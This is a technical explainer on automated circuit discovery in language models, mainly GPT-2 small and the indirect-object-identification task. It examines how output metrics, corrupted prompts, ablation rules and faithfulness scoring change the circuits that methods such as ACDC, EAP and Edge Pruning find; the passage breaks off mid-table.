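# How metrics, corrupted prompts and search settings change the circuits found in language models

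## What a circuit discovery run takes in and returns

Circuit discovery methods locate the parts of a neural network that produce a particular behaviour. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain a trained network by the computations inside it. A run takes in a network and a set of example prompts and returns a circuit, a small subgraph of the network that should reproduce the behaviour with everything else switched off. Researchers found the early circuits by hand, intervening on one component at a time. Software now does much of the searching, and the circuit it returns depends on a few settings as well as on the network.

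The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. A language model that reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out by hand how GPT-2 small does this, and their explanation involves 26 attention heads in seven classes. GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and has only 124 million parameters, but much of the work on automated discovery still uses it, partly so that new results can be compared with earlier ones.

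### The network as a graph

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and one MLP block, which transforms the information at each position separately. Every head and MLP block reads from the residual stream, a running total, and adds its own output to it. The input to each component is therefore the sum of the input embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. The computation graph represents each term in this sum as a separate edge between two nodes. Its nodes are the heads, the MLP blocks, the input embedding and the model's output.

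A head reads the stream three times over, to form a query and a key (which together fix where the head looks) and a value (what it copies from there). With these as separate inputs, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, the figure that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) give in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, checks it with a count short enough to repeat. Number the layers $b = 0, \dots, 11$. The heads of layer $b$ can read $1 + 13b$ earlier outputs (the embedding, and 13 components for each earlier layer), so 12 heads with three inputs each have $36(1 + 13b)$ incoming edges. The MLP block reads the same outputs plus the 12 heads of its own layer, which makes $13 + 13b$. The final output reads all 157 sources. Over the 12 layers this comes to

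$$31{,}320 + 1{,}014 + 157 = 32{,}491.$$

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) count 32,923 edges for the same model. That is 432 more, exactly three per head, so they probably also count the step from each query, key and value input into its own head as an edge. Merging each head's three inputs into one reduces the count to 11,611. How finely to divide the network is therefore a setting that someone has to choose before running any prompts.

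### Clean runs, corrupted runs and patching

To test whether an edge matters, researchers switch it off and see how the output changes. Switching an edge off usually means replacing its value with the one it takes on a second, corrupted prompt. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues create this prompt by replacing the repeated name with a third name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". The model then assigns "Mary" and "John" about equal probability. The rest of the sentence is unchanged, so the two runs differ mainly in the information about which name appeared twice.

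Patching involves running the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted prompt, then running it again on one of them with one activation replaced by its value from the other run. The rest of the computation proceeds normally. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions, noising and denoising. Noising puts a corrupted value into a clean run to test whether the clean value was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

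Noising and denoising can give different results for the same edge. For example, the IOI behaviour can be measured by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". This difference might be 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If two edges carry the same information and either is enough to produce the behaviour, noising one of them leaves the difference at 4, so that edge looks useless. Denoising the same edge raises the difference from 0 to 4, so it looks like the whole mechanism.

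Testing an entire circuit is the same operation on thousands of edges at once. Let $i_e$ be 1 if edge $e$ is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. In the scheme of Hanna and colleagues, each node $v$ then receives

$$\sum_{e = (u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u ,$$

where $z'_u$ is the output of node $u$ on the corrupted prompt and $z_u$ is its output in the current run (which may itself be partly corrupted, since $u$ has ablated inputs of its own). With every edge in the circuit this is the ordinary clean run, and with none it is the corrupted run. Filling the gaps with corrupted activations is one ablation rule among several; other researchers fill them with zeros or with means.

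### From prompts to a circuit

Most runs follow the same chain of steps.

| Link | In the IOI example | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Sentences in which one of two names recurs | The researcher picks the task and template; a generator draws the names |
| Corrupted prompts | The same sentences with a third name in place of the repeated one | The researcher, or the author of the dataset |
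| Ablation rule | Insert the value from the corrupted run | The researcher, or the software's default |
| Metric | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | The researcher |
| Edge scores | Change in the metric when one edge is off, or an estimate of it | The network, by way of the chosen method |
| Averaging | Mean score over all prompts | Usually the method's author |
| Selection rule | Keep the 200 highest-scoring edges, or all above a threshold | The method's author fixes the form, the researcher the number |
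| Circuit | A list of edges | Nobody: it follows from the links above |

In symbols, close to those that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) use in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write $S(e; x, x')$ for the score of edge $e$ on a prompt $x$ with corrupted partner $x'$. The run averages over $n$ pairs and applies a selection rule $\mathcal{A}$ with hyperparameters $\Lambda$:

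$$\hat S(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e; x_i, x'_i), \qquad C = \mathcal{A}\big(\hat S, \Lambda\big).$$

The network's weights affect the result only through $S$, unless a selection rule runs the model again. Researchers choose everything else, and $\hat S$ also varies from sample to sample because it is a sample mean. A published circuit therefore comes from one particular set of choices. Mahale writes each run as a tuple of such choices, including the discovery objective, the ablation operator, the source of corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant and the random seed.

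### Three ways to search

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, prunes greedily. It starts from the full graph $G$, visits the nodes from the output back towards the input, and tries the incoming edges of each node one at a time. For each it overwrites the edge with its corrupted value, runs the model, and measures the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the pruned model's whole output distribution lies from the full model's. If $H$ is the graph as it stands and $H_{\text{new}}$ is $H$ without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

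$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau ,$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is the researcher's to set. On the Greater-Than task, in which the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, one run kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. The price is a forward pass for every edge tested.

Gradient methods avoid that price by estimating all the edge scores together. In edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, the score of an edge from $u$ to $v$ is

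$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L ,$$

the change in the edge's value multiplied by the slope of the loss $L$ at the input of $v$. (The loss is just the metric with its sign flipped.) Two forward passes and one backward pass give every score, and the method keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. The weak point is that EAP takes the slope only at the clean value. If the loss happens to be flat there, the edge scores near zero however much the output would change further along. KL divergence is the extreme case: on the clean run it equals zero, its minimum, so its gradient vanishes and every edge scores nothing. Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), which averages the slope over several points, five in their experiments, on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean input. That also makes KL divergence usable.

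Méloux and colleagues describe ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG as methods that restore clean values. Judging by the formulas, "noising" seems a better label, because each method estimates the effect of replacing a value in the run with a corrupted one. By the end of an ACDC search, though, most of the run is already corrupted.

The third family turns the choice of edges into a training problem. Every edge gets a mask, a number between 0 (ablated) and 1 (kept). Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together so that the masked model preserves the behaviour, while a penalty on kept edges, the sparsity weight, pushes the masks towards 0. At the end, every mask must be 0 or 1. Edge Pruning masks only edges, while DiscoGP, from *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), also masks the weights and afterwards removes fragments that no longer connect to the input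 or the output. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Edge Pruning recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. Its results had nearly the same sparsity and faithfulness across random initialisations, although two runs can match on both measures and keep different edges.

### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Raw metric values are hard to compare across tasks, so most papers normalise. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use

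$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $m(C)$ is the metric with only the circuit intact, $m(G)$ the metric for the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the metric for the empty circuit, with every edge ablated. A circuit that does no better than the empty one gets 0, and one that matches the full model gets 1. For scale, when Conmy and colleagues tested the hand-found IOI circuit it reached a logit difference of 3.24 against the model's 4.11. If the empty circuit scores 0, as it roughly should when the corrupted prompt favours neither name, the faithfulness is 3.24/4.11, or about 0.79. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that reach at least 0.85 with one or two per cent of the edges, and as they remark, many circuits may reach a given level.

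Faithfulness can be above 1 or below 0. On a Python docstring completion task, one of the ACDC circuits had a logit difference of 0.58, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so the circuit's faithfulness was above 1. This can happen when the search removes components that make the right answer less likely. Rai and colleagues got a score of −0.17 when they ran a circuit for addition on a task about which object is in which box.

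Should a circuit that beats the model count as better or worse than one that matches it? *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has a score for each answer. Both use the faithfulness $f(C_k)$ of a method's circuits at many sizes, with $k$ the proportion of edges kept, so that no single threshold decides the comparison:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk .$$

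The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is best at 0. A faithfulness of 1.4 improves CPR but worsens CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CMD when the aim is to explain everything the model does on the task, including unwanted behaviour.

### Measuring overlap

Faithfulness compares a circuit with the model. To compare two circuits with each other, most papers use the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union: the number of edges that both contain, divided by the number that either contains,

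$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} .$$

The Jaccard index is lower than intuition suggests. Two circuits of 200 edges each that share 100 edges score 100/300, or 0.33. The index also depends on the circuits' relative sizes. A 50-edge circuit entirely inside a 200-edge circuit scores only 0.25, so changing the threshold can lower the index even when the ranking of edges stays the same.

A low value still needs a baseline. Draw two circuits of $k$ edges at random from a graph with $|E|$ edges, and they share about $k^2/|E|$ of them. Dividing by the size of the union gives an approximate chance overlap of

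$$\frac{k^2/|E|}{2k - k^2/|E|} = \frac{k}{2|E| - k} .$$

For $k = 200$ in GPT-2 small, the expected overlap between two random circuits is 200/64,782, or about 0.003, which means they share about one edge. At 10,000 edges, the expected overlap is 0.18. Beating the random baseline is therefore easy at small sizes, and Mahale warns against reading much into it. Random draws also ignore connectivity. A real circuit has to link the input to the output, and that alone should make two real circuits more likely to share edges.

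### Finding a circuit and grading it

A circuit discovery run takes in prompts, corrupted prompts, an ablation rule and a metric. Grading the finished circuit requires the same kinds of inputs, but they can differ from the ones used to find it. Rai and colleagues find circuits on one group of prompts and grade them on another. In one experiment, Conmy and colleagues searched with KL divergence and then graded the circuits by task loss, with similar results either way. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) grades circuits by ablating unused edges to zero by default, and it counts an IOI prompt as correct if the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one. A logit difference of 0.1 therefore counts as correct, just as a difference of 4 does.

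*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) breaks ablation down into six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or longer branches, what value to insert, at which token positions, in which direction, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the earlier studies it tabulates made all six choices the same way. The study that found the docstring circuit patched specific token positions during discovery but all positions during evaluation.

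A circuit's score depends on which edges count as part of it, a choice that is easy to overlook. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares edge-level grading, which leaves intact only the edges the search selected, with source-level grading, which leaves intact every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected edge. On a copying task, source-level accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher for the same circuits.

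Some papers grade circuits by how closely they match one that people found by hand. Conmy and colleagues did this for IOI, with a reference circuit of 1,041 edges. They built it by connecting every head in one class to every head in the next wherever the original diagram links the two classes, so it surely includes edges that nobody had tested individually. They acknowledge that such references are not fully reliable.

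Experiments on instability are easier to interpret when the settings for finding a circuit are kept separate from those for grading it. If a researcher changes the metric for both, a different score may come from a different circuit or from the new grading metric. Keeping the grading settings fixed while varying the search settings isolates the effect on the circuit. This effect can be large. The 2023 paper that introduced ACDC, an automated search method, calls its algorithms "very sensitive to hyperparameter and metric choice", and ACDC's main hyperparameter is the threshold $\tau$. The paper reports the same sensitivity to the corrupted prompts.

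## How the output metric changes the circuit

The metric reduces a model's output to one number. GPT-2 small outputs about 50,000 logits at every position, one for each token in its vocabulary, so this reduction discards a lot of information. Two metrics that discard different information can score the same edge differently, so a search with one may keep edges that a search with the other removes.

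### Five metrics and what each leaves out

In this section, $\ell(t)$ is the logit of token $t$ and $p(t)$ is its probability, which softmax computes by exponentiating all the logits and dividing each result by their sum. The right answer is $r$ and the wrong answer is $w$, or $R$ and $W$ where there are several of each. The full model's probabilities are $p_G$.

| Metric | Definition | What it ignores |
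|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | $\ell(r) - \ell(w)$ | Every other token, and any shift that moves both logits equally |
| Probability difference | $\sum_{t \in R} p(t) - \sum_{t \in W} p(t)$ | How the probability divides within each group |
| KL divergence | $\sum_t p_G(t) \ln \frac{p_G(t)}{p(t)}$ | Which answer is right, and whether a change helps or hurts it |
| Cross-entropy on the answer | $-\ln p(r)$ | Which wrong tokens get the remaining probability, and what the full model does |
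| Accuracy | Share of prompts on which $r$ ranks first | The margin |

Probability difference is used for tasks with many right answers. If a Greater-Than prompt gives 1741 as the start year, 58 two-digit endings are right and 42 are wrong. Hanna and colleagues subtract the total probability of the wrong endings from that of the right ones. Doing the same with logits would not work, because adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the difference by 16. Using the mean logit of each group avoids this problem, though Hanna and colleagues find it "not entirely satisfying".

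KL divergence needs no list of right answers, so it applies to any task. It also has a natural target, since it reaches 0 only when the circuit reproduces the model's output exactly. Cross-entropy has no such target, so a circuit that gives the right answer, "Mary", a probability of 0.99 scores better than a model that gives it 0.84, even though the circuit misrepresents the model.

Accuracy can require the right answer to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, or only higher than the wrong name. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* uses the second definition for IOI.

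### Two edges, two rankings

These metrics can give different results even with a vocabulary of three tokens. Suppose the full model's logits for "Mary", "John" and "the" are 4, 2 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Ablating edge A lowers the logits for both names by 2, giving 2, 0 and 1. Ablating edge B raises only the logit for "John", giving 4, 3 and 1.

| Effect of ablation | Edge A | Edge B | Edge that ranks higher |
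|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit difference | 0 | 1 | B |
| Fall in probability difference | 0.154 | 0.284 | B |
| Fall in probability of "Mary" | 0.179 | 0.138 | A |
| KL divergence | 0.154 | 0.065 | A |
| Rise in cross-entropy | 0.238 | 0.179 | A |
| Change in accuracy | 0 | 0 | Neither |

A search limited to one edge would keep B under logit difference and A under KL divergence. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between the edges, because "Mary" remains the top prediction either way. A fixed threshold makes the comparison even harder, because the threshold is in the metric's units.

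The reason for the disagreement becomes clear if KL divergence is split into two parts, one for names against everything else and one for "Mary" against "John":

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = D_{\text{name or not}} + p_G(\text{name}) \cdot D_{\text{which name}} .$$

The two terms are 0.154 and 0 for edge A, and about 0.001 and 0.064 for edge B. Edge A supports the model's tendency to produce a name at all, and edge B supports the choice between the names. Logit difference depends only on that choice. If the KL divergence on a prompt is 0, the circuit's logit difference matches the model's, but a matching logit difference does not imply a KL divergence of 0.

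If the circuit also lacks a second edge like A, the logits are 0 for "Mary", −2 for "John" and 1 for "the". The logit difference between the names is still 2, as in the full model, but the most likely next word is now "the". Accuracy is 100% if "Mary" only needs a higher logit than "John", and 0% if it needs the highest logit of any word. Whether edge A belongs in the IOI circuit therefore depends on whether the task is to choose between two names or to work out that a name should come next. Researchers usually answer this question implicitly when they choose a metric.

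### The case for logit difference

In 2023 there was no standard output metric. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared probability, logit difference and KL divergence on the same experiments. For IOI they took 500 prompts and made each corrupted prompt by changing the repeated name to the other one, so that "John gave" became "Mary gave". They then ran GPT-2 small on the corrupted prompt and restored the clean output of one attention head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

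Logit difference and KL divergence both detected two "negative name movers", heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer first, then head), which lower the model's performance on IOI. Probability missed 11.10. On the corrupted prompts, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. The cut-off for detection was −0.027, two standard deviations (0.015 each) below the mean effect of 0.003, so a harmful head had to push the probability almost to zero to be detected. Head 11.10 scored −0.022.

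Zhang and Nanda then used a harsher corruption, replacing all three names in the prompt with unrelated ones. The probability of the original answer was now about 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither head. Logit difference still detected both, because a logit can keep falling when the probability is already close to 0. The same problem should arise when the probability is close to 1 and can barely rise.

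The metric also changed where a fact appeared to be stored. On prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, five adjacent layers at a time. They compared the total effect at the last token of the subject with the effect at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by substituting another subject, the last token's effect was 4.33 times as large with probability as the metric, but only 1.22 times as large with logit difference. When they corrupted the subject with random noise instead, the ratio was 1.74 with probability and 0.77 with logit difference, so the choice of metric changed which position had the larger effect.

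They argue for logit difference using a hypothetical head that raises the logits of all names, which is edge A from the example above. They hold that such a head is important but not part of the IOI circuit. Subtracting one name's logit from the other's removes the head's effect, while using probability as the metric does not.

The argument against probability is stronger than the argument for preferring logit difference to KL divergence. Simple arithmetic shows that probability can change little near its limits, whereas the preference for logit difference depends on defining the task as the choice between names. Zhang and Nanda do not argue strongly for this preference, and they describe KL divergence as a reasonable metric for circuit discovery too. Their experiments patched single heads and small groups of layers in models of up to 6 billion parameters, so they provide little direct evidence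 about automated searches over thousands of edges.

### KL divergence against the task metric in automated search

The ACDC paper recommends KL divergence because it works for every task. Hanna and colleagues used logit difference for tasks with one right answer and probability difference for tasks with several. They chose logit difference partly because of Zhang and Nanda's finding about probability. They also ran EAP-IG and direct activation patching again with KL divergence, and evaluated all the circuits with the task's own metric.

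No metric was clearly best overall. On IOI with logit difference, circuits from activation patching soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. This gap did not appear with KL divergence. KL divergence did best on hypernymy, where the model must complete "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems". With that metric, EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit by 2,000 edges, when plain EAP was about halfway to full faithfulness. Activation patching, which EAP-IG is supposed to approximate, never found a circuit that good. Hanna and colleagues treat this as a possible warning sign: the EAP-IG circuit may score well because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer.

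Whether a search keeps negative name mover heads depends on how it treats the sign of an effect. Ablating one of these heads raises the logit difference, so a rule that keeps only edges whose removal hurts performance will discard it. KL divergence increases whichever way the output moves, so a search that uses it keeps the head. Hanna and colleagues get a similar result with logit difference by ranking edges by the absolute value of their scores. They note that ranking by signed score would give circuits that perform better but describe the model less well.

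KL divergence can also produce infinite values. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report this for Pythia-160M, a small open model, in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. Computers round very small softmax probabilities down to zero, and the formula then divides by zero. Working with log-probabilities throughout should avoid most of these errors. Wu and colleagues left KL divergence out of their main results, but say the runs they completed pointed to the same conclusions.

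### Does KL divergence find a more stable circuit?

Edge Pruning normally trains its edge masks to minimise KL divergence from the full model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues replaced this loss with cross-entropy and repeated the search on GPT-2 small with different random seeds. We added the last column below by applying the earlier formula for chance overlap to the average circuit size.

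| Task | Loss | Lowest overlap between seeds | Average edges | Accuracy | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Cross-entropy | 0.064 | 320 | 98.65% | 0.005 |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.340 | 499 | 96.95% | 0.008 |
| Docstring | Cross-entropy | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.75% | 0.028 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.25% | 0.056 |

Changing only the loss function, with the same model, task and search method, raised the lowest overlap between any two seeds' circuits on IOI from 0.064 to 0.340. A typical pair may overlap much more.

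The KL circuits are also larger, and larger circuits overlap more by chance. On IOI, this explains almost none of the increase in overlap, since chance overlap rises by only 0.003. It matters a little more on docstring, where the lowest overlap is about four times chance with cross-entropy and six times chance with KL divergence. That improvement is much smaller than the increase in raw overlap.

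*All Circuits Lead to Rome* calls the higher overlap a "seeming algorithmic stability". It says the likely reason is that matching the whole vocabulary forces the search to keep edges that maintain the model's general output, whatever the task. These edges would then recur from seed to seed, while the edges that choose between the names could vary as freely as before. The circuit sizes fit this explanation, since the KL circuits have about 1.6 times as many edges on IOI and twice as many on docstring. The KL circuits are also less accurate at the task.

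Another interpretation is that cross-entropy is the less suitable metric. It rewards any subgraph that makes "Mary" likely, even one that relies on a route the full model hardly uses or is more confident than the full model. Many subgraphs could do this, and KL divergence rules out most of them by requiring the circuit to copy the model, including its mistakes. Under this interpretation, the lower accuracy of the circuit found with KL divergence is not a flaw. It also isn't clear that cross-entropy is the more task-specific loss. By the definition given earlier, it rewards edge A as well as edge B, and in the three-token example it ranks A first.

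The table can't show which reading is right, because changing the loss changed both how much of the vocabulary the circuit had to get right and its target, which went from the model's own output to the correct answer. Training the masks on only the "which name" term of the KL divergence could separate these effects. That loss would still require the circuit to copy the model, but only in its choice between "Mary" and "John". If the overlap stayed near 0.34, copying the model would be the source of the stability. If it fell back towards 0.06, the stable edges would mostly be ones that maintain general output.

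For now, the second reading seems right about what cross-entropy fails to exclude, and the first is probably right about many of the extra edges. Either way, high overlap under KL divergence is weak evidence for a single IOI mechanism, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer acceptable circuits, whether or not the edges it adds are relevant to the task. The test also varied only the loss and the seed, so it can't measure how much of the instability comes from the metric when other settings vary too.

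### What normalising does to a score

The metric can be normalised using the model's average values on corrupted and on clean prompts. If these two constants are the same for every prompt, normalising leaves the ranking of edges unchanged but changes what a given score means.

The baselines that Hanna and colleagues publish for GPT-2 small show how much. On IOI the average logit difference is 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones, so a circuit with no preference between the names gets a faithfulness of about 0, as one would expect. Their gender-bias task measures how much more likely "she" is than "he" after a sentence such as "The nurse said that", with the signs reversed for stereotypically male jobs. The corrupted prompt replaces the nurse with a man. Here the clean average is 0.88 and the corrupted average is −3.22. A circuit with no preference for either pronoun therefore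 gets

$$\frac{0 - (-3.22)}{0.88 - (-3.22)} = 0.79 .$$

It shows no gender bias, yet it has a faithfulness of 0.79 for reproducing the model's gender bias. A faithfulness of 0.8 is therefore a strong result on IOI but a very weak one on this task. The difference comes from the corrupted baseline.

### Averaging over prompts

A faithfulness score for a whole dataset also requires a decision about when to divide. Let $Q_G^n$ be the full model's change in the metric between the corrupted and the clean version of prompt $n$, and $Q_C^n$ the same change for the circuit. One option is to add up over the $N$ prompts first and divide once, and the other is to divide on each prompt and then average:

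$$\frac{\sum_n Q_C^n}{\sum_n Q_G^n} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{Q_C^n}{Q_G^n} .$$

The first is a ratio of means and the second is a mean of ratios, and they can give very different values. For example, if the model's values on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1 and the circuit's are 3.6 and 0.5, the circuit is off by 0.4 on both. Both means are 2.05, so the ratio of means is 1, a perfect score. The individual ratios are 0.9 and 5, and their mean is 2.95.

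A circuit's score can depend on how recovery is averaged over prompts. Wang and colleagues reported that their hand-found IOI circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference, calculated as a ratio of means. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* instead computes the percentage recovered on each prompt and then averages, which gives a substantially different result. The circuit also does much better on some prompts than on others, which the single figure of 87% doesn't show.

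Wu and colleagues argue that most of the spread between prompts is harmless. They studied *unfaithfulness*, $|1 - Q_C/Q_G|$, which is ideally 0. One task was subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, on prompts of the form "The keys from the cabinets", where the verb must be plural. With circuits of about 826 edges, most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. Averaging edge scores over prompts was not the main cause, because in this experiment they searched for a separate circuit on every prompt.

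That same prompt had an unfaithfulness of 0.267 with a 31-edge circuit and about 80 with a larger one. On a single prompt, a small circuit can agree with the model by coincidence, and the agreement may disappear as the circuit grows, even though adding edges should bring it closer to the model. To reduce this noise, Wu and colleagues take the worst score among all circuits of the given size or larger.

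They then found that the prompts with extreme values were mostly those where $Q_G$ was close to zero. The undivided gap, $|Q_C - Q_G|$, tended to be smaller on those prompts, so the circuit's output was fairly close to the model's, and dividing by a tiny number inflated the difference. The pattern held for most sentence templates in three tasks and two models. Greater-Than was an exception because the gap first rose with $Q_G$ and then fell, and they removed the top 30% of each template's range before computing that correlation.

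The division does not explain everything. The paper also describes "selective contribution scaling", in which a stronger response to a prompt comes with much larger contributions from the most important edges but only slightly larger ones from the thousands of minor edges. On a prompt with a weak response, the minor edges therefore make up a larger share of the total, and a circuit of fixed size misses more of it. The loss is small in absolute terms but real as a proportion of the model's response to that prompt, so the paper's description, "largely benign", is fair as long as nobody uses the circuit to explain the weak cases.

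Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of means for scoring a whole dataset. Gradient methods average edge scores over prompts before choosing edges, so the search works on the total change over the dataset, and the score should measure the same thing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead divide each prompt's metric by its own $Q_G$ before the search. That would make the search match the mean of ratios and also change the circuit, because prompts with weak responses would get more weight in every edge score.

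Their recommendation deals with small denominators, but the ratio of means has a fault of its own, which the two-prompt example was built to show. The circuit there was wrong on both prompts and still scored a perfect 1, because an error of −0.4 cancelled one of +0.4. Adding up the absolute errors before dividing avoids both problems:

$$\frac{\sum_n |Q_C^n - Q_G^n|}{\sum_n |Q_G^n|} = \frac{0.8}{4.1} \approx 0.20 .$$

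The value is now 0 only if the circuit matches the model on every prompt, and no prompt can dominate just because its own denominator is small.

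## How the ablation rule changes the circuit

The ablation rule sets the value that replaces a switched-off edge. When a 200-edge circuit in GPT-2 small runs on its own, the rule sets the values on more than 99% of the model's edges. The circuit's score therefore depends heavily on values from outside the circuit.

### Five replacement values

In the formulas below, $z_u(x)$ is the output of node $u$ on prompt $x$, and $z_{u,j}(x)$ is its output at token position $j$. $X$ is a prompt drawn from the task, and $x'$ is the corrupted prompt paired with $x$. $M(x)$ is the model's output, $M_u(x, a)$ is the model's output when the constant $a$ replaces the output of $u$, and $L$ measures how far apart two model outputs are.

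| Rule | Replacement | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Nothing that the node writes |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X,j}[z_{u,j}(X)]$ | What the node writes on average, over all prompts and positions |
| Position-wise mean | $\mathbb{E}_X[z_{u,j}(X)]$ | What the prompts have in common at position $j$ |
| Resample | $z_u(x')$ | Everything that $x$ and $x'$ have in common |
| Optimal | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_X\, L(M_u(X,a), M(X))$ | A constant fitted to disturb the output as little as possible |

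Zero ablation removes the most, but zero is an arbitrary value. If a head writes about 3 on every prompt, training has adjusted the later layers to a 3, and a 0 may disrupt them as much as a 6 would. When *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) zeroes a component, it leaves the first token position unchanged, because that position holds the same padding token in every prompt and heads may read from it when no word gives a strong signal. An older method, adding random noise to the input embeddings, can also put the model in an unusual state, and some of the original information survives the noise.

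The mean can also be an unusual value, as when a head always writes either +2 or −2 and so has a mean of 0. A single mean over all positions mixes what a head writes at a name with what it writes at a verb, so Li and Janson take a separate mean at each position. If prompts differ in length and only one reaches position 20, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, and inserting it removes nothing. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

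Resampling inserts a value that the node produced on another prompt. That prompt can be a random one from the same task or a matched corrupted prompt, which differs from the original only in what its designer chose to change. Each inserted value is normal on its own, but the combination of values may not be. If one head still carries evidence for "Mary" while another now carries evidence for "John", the later layers receive a mixture that no real prompt produces.

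### A constant signal in one head

A toy example with two heads shows how the ablation rule can reverse their ranking. Let $s$ be +1 when "Mary" is the right answer and −1 when "John" is, with each name right on half of the prompts. Head A writes $3 + s$ and head B writes $2s$. The constant 3 signals that a name comes next, and $s$ indicates which one. On a prompt with $s = +1$, A writes 4 and B writes 2.

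| Rule | New value of A | Change in A | New value of B | Change in B | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | A |
| Mean | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | B |
| Resample from $s = -1$ | 2 | 2 | −2 | 4 | B |

A looks twice as important as B under zero ablation, but half as important as B when we replace outputs with their mean or their value from the other prompt. Zero ablation removes A's constant 3, while both of those replacements include it.

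Mean ablation and resampling rank the heads in the same order here but can still lead to different circuits. Resampling changes each head by twice as much, because the mean lies halfway between the two cases. With a threshold of 1.5, a search would keep only B under mean ablation but both heads under resampling.

Whether the ranking reverses also depends on the metric. The table counts changes in what each head writes, but losing A's constant 3 would not change the logit difference. If the heads' outputs simply add up, zero ablation would then change the logit difference by 1 for A and 2 for B, and B would rank first under all three rules. KL divergence would reflect the loss of the 3. A search therefore includes the mechanism for producing a name only if the ablation rule removes it and the metric changes as a result.

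To measure how much the rules disagree, Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, one at a time, on IOI prompts and recorded the KL divergence from the full model. The last column compares each rule's ranking of the components with the ranking from matched corrupted prompts, in which random names replace the original ones.

| Replacement | Average loss | Rank correlation with matched corrupted prompts |
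|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Value from a random IOI prompt | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Value from the matched corrupted prompt | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

Zero ablation gives the ranking that differs most from the others, as we would expect from the two-head example. But zero ablation also tends to disrupt later layers, which could have the same effect, and these correlations can't distinguish between the two explanations.

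### Re-testing published circuits

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* was the first systematic test of ablation rules on whole published circuits. It covered three: the IOI circuit, the docstring circuit from a four-layer model with only attention heads, and a Pythia-2.8B circuit for recalling which sport a famous athlete plays. The circuits stayed the same, so every difference in score came from how they were tested.

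| Circuit | Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
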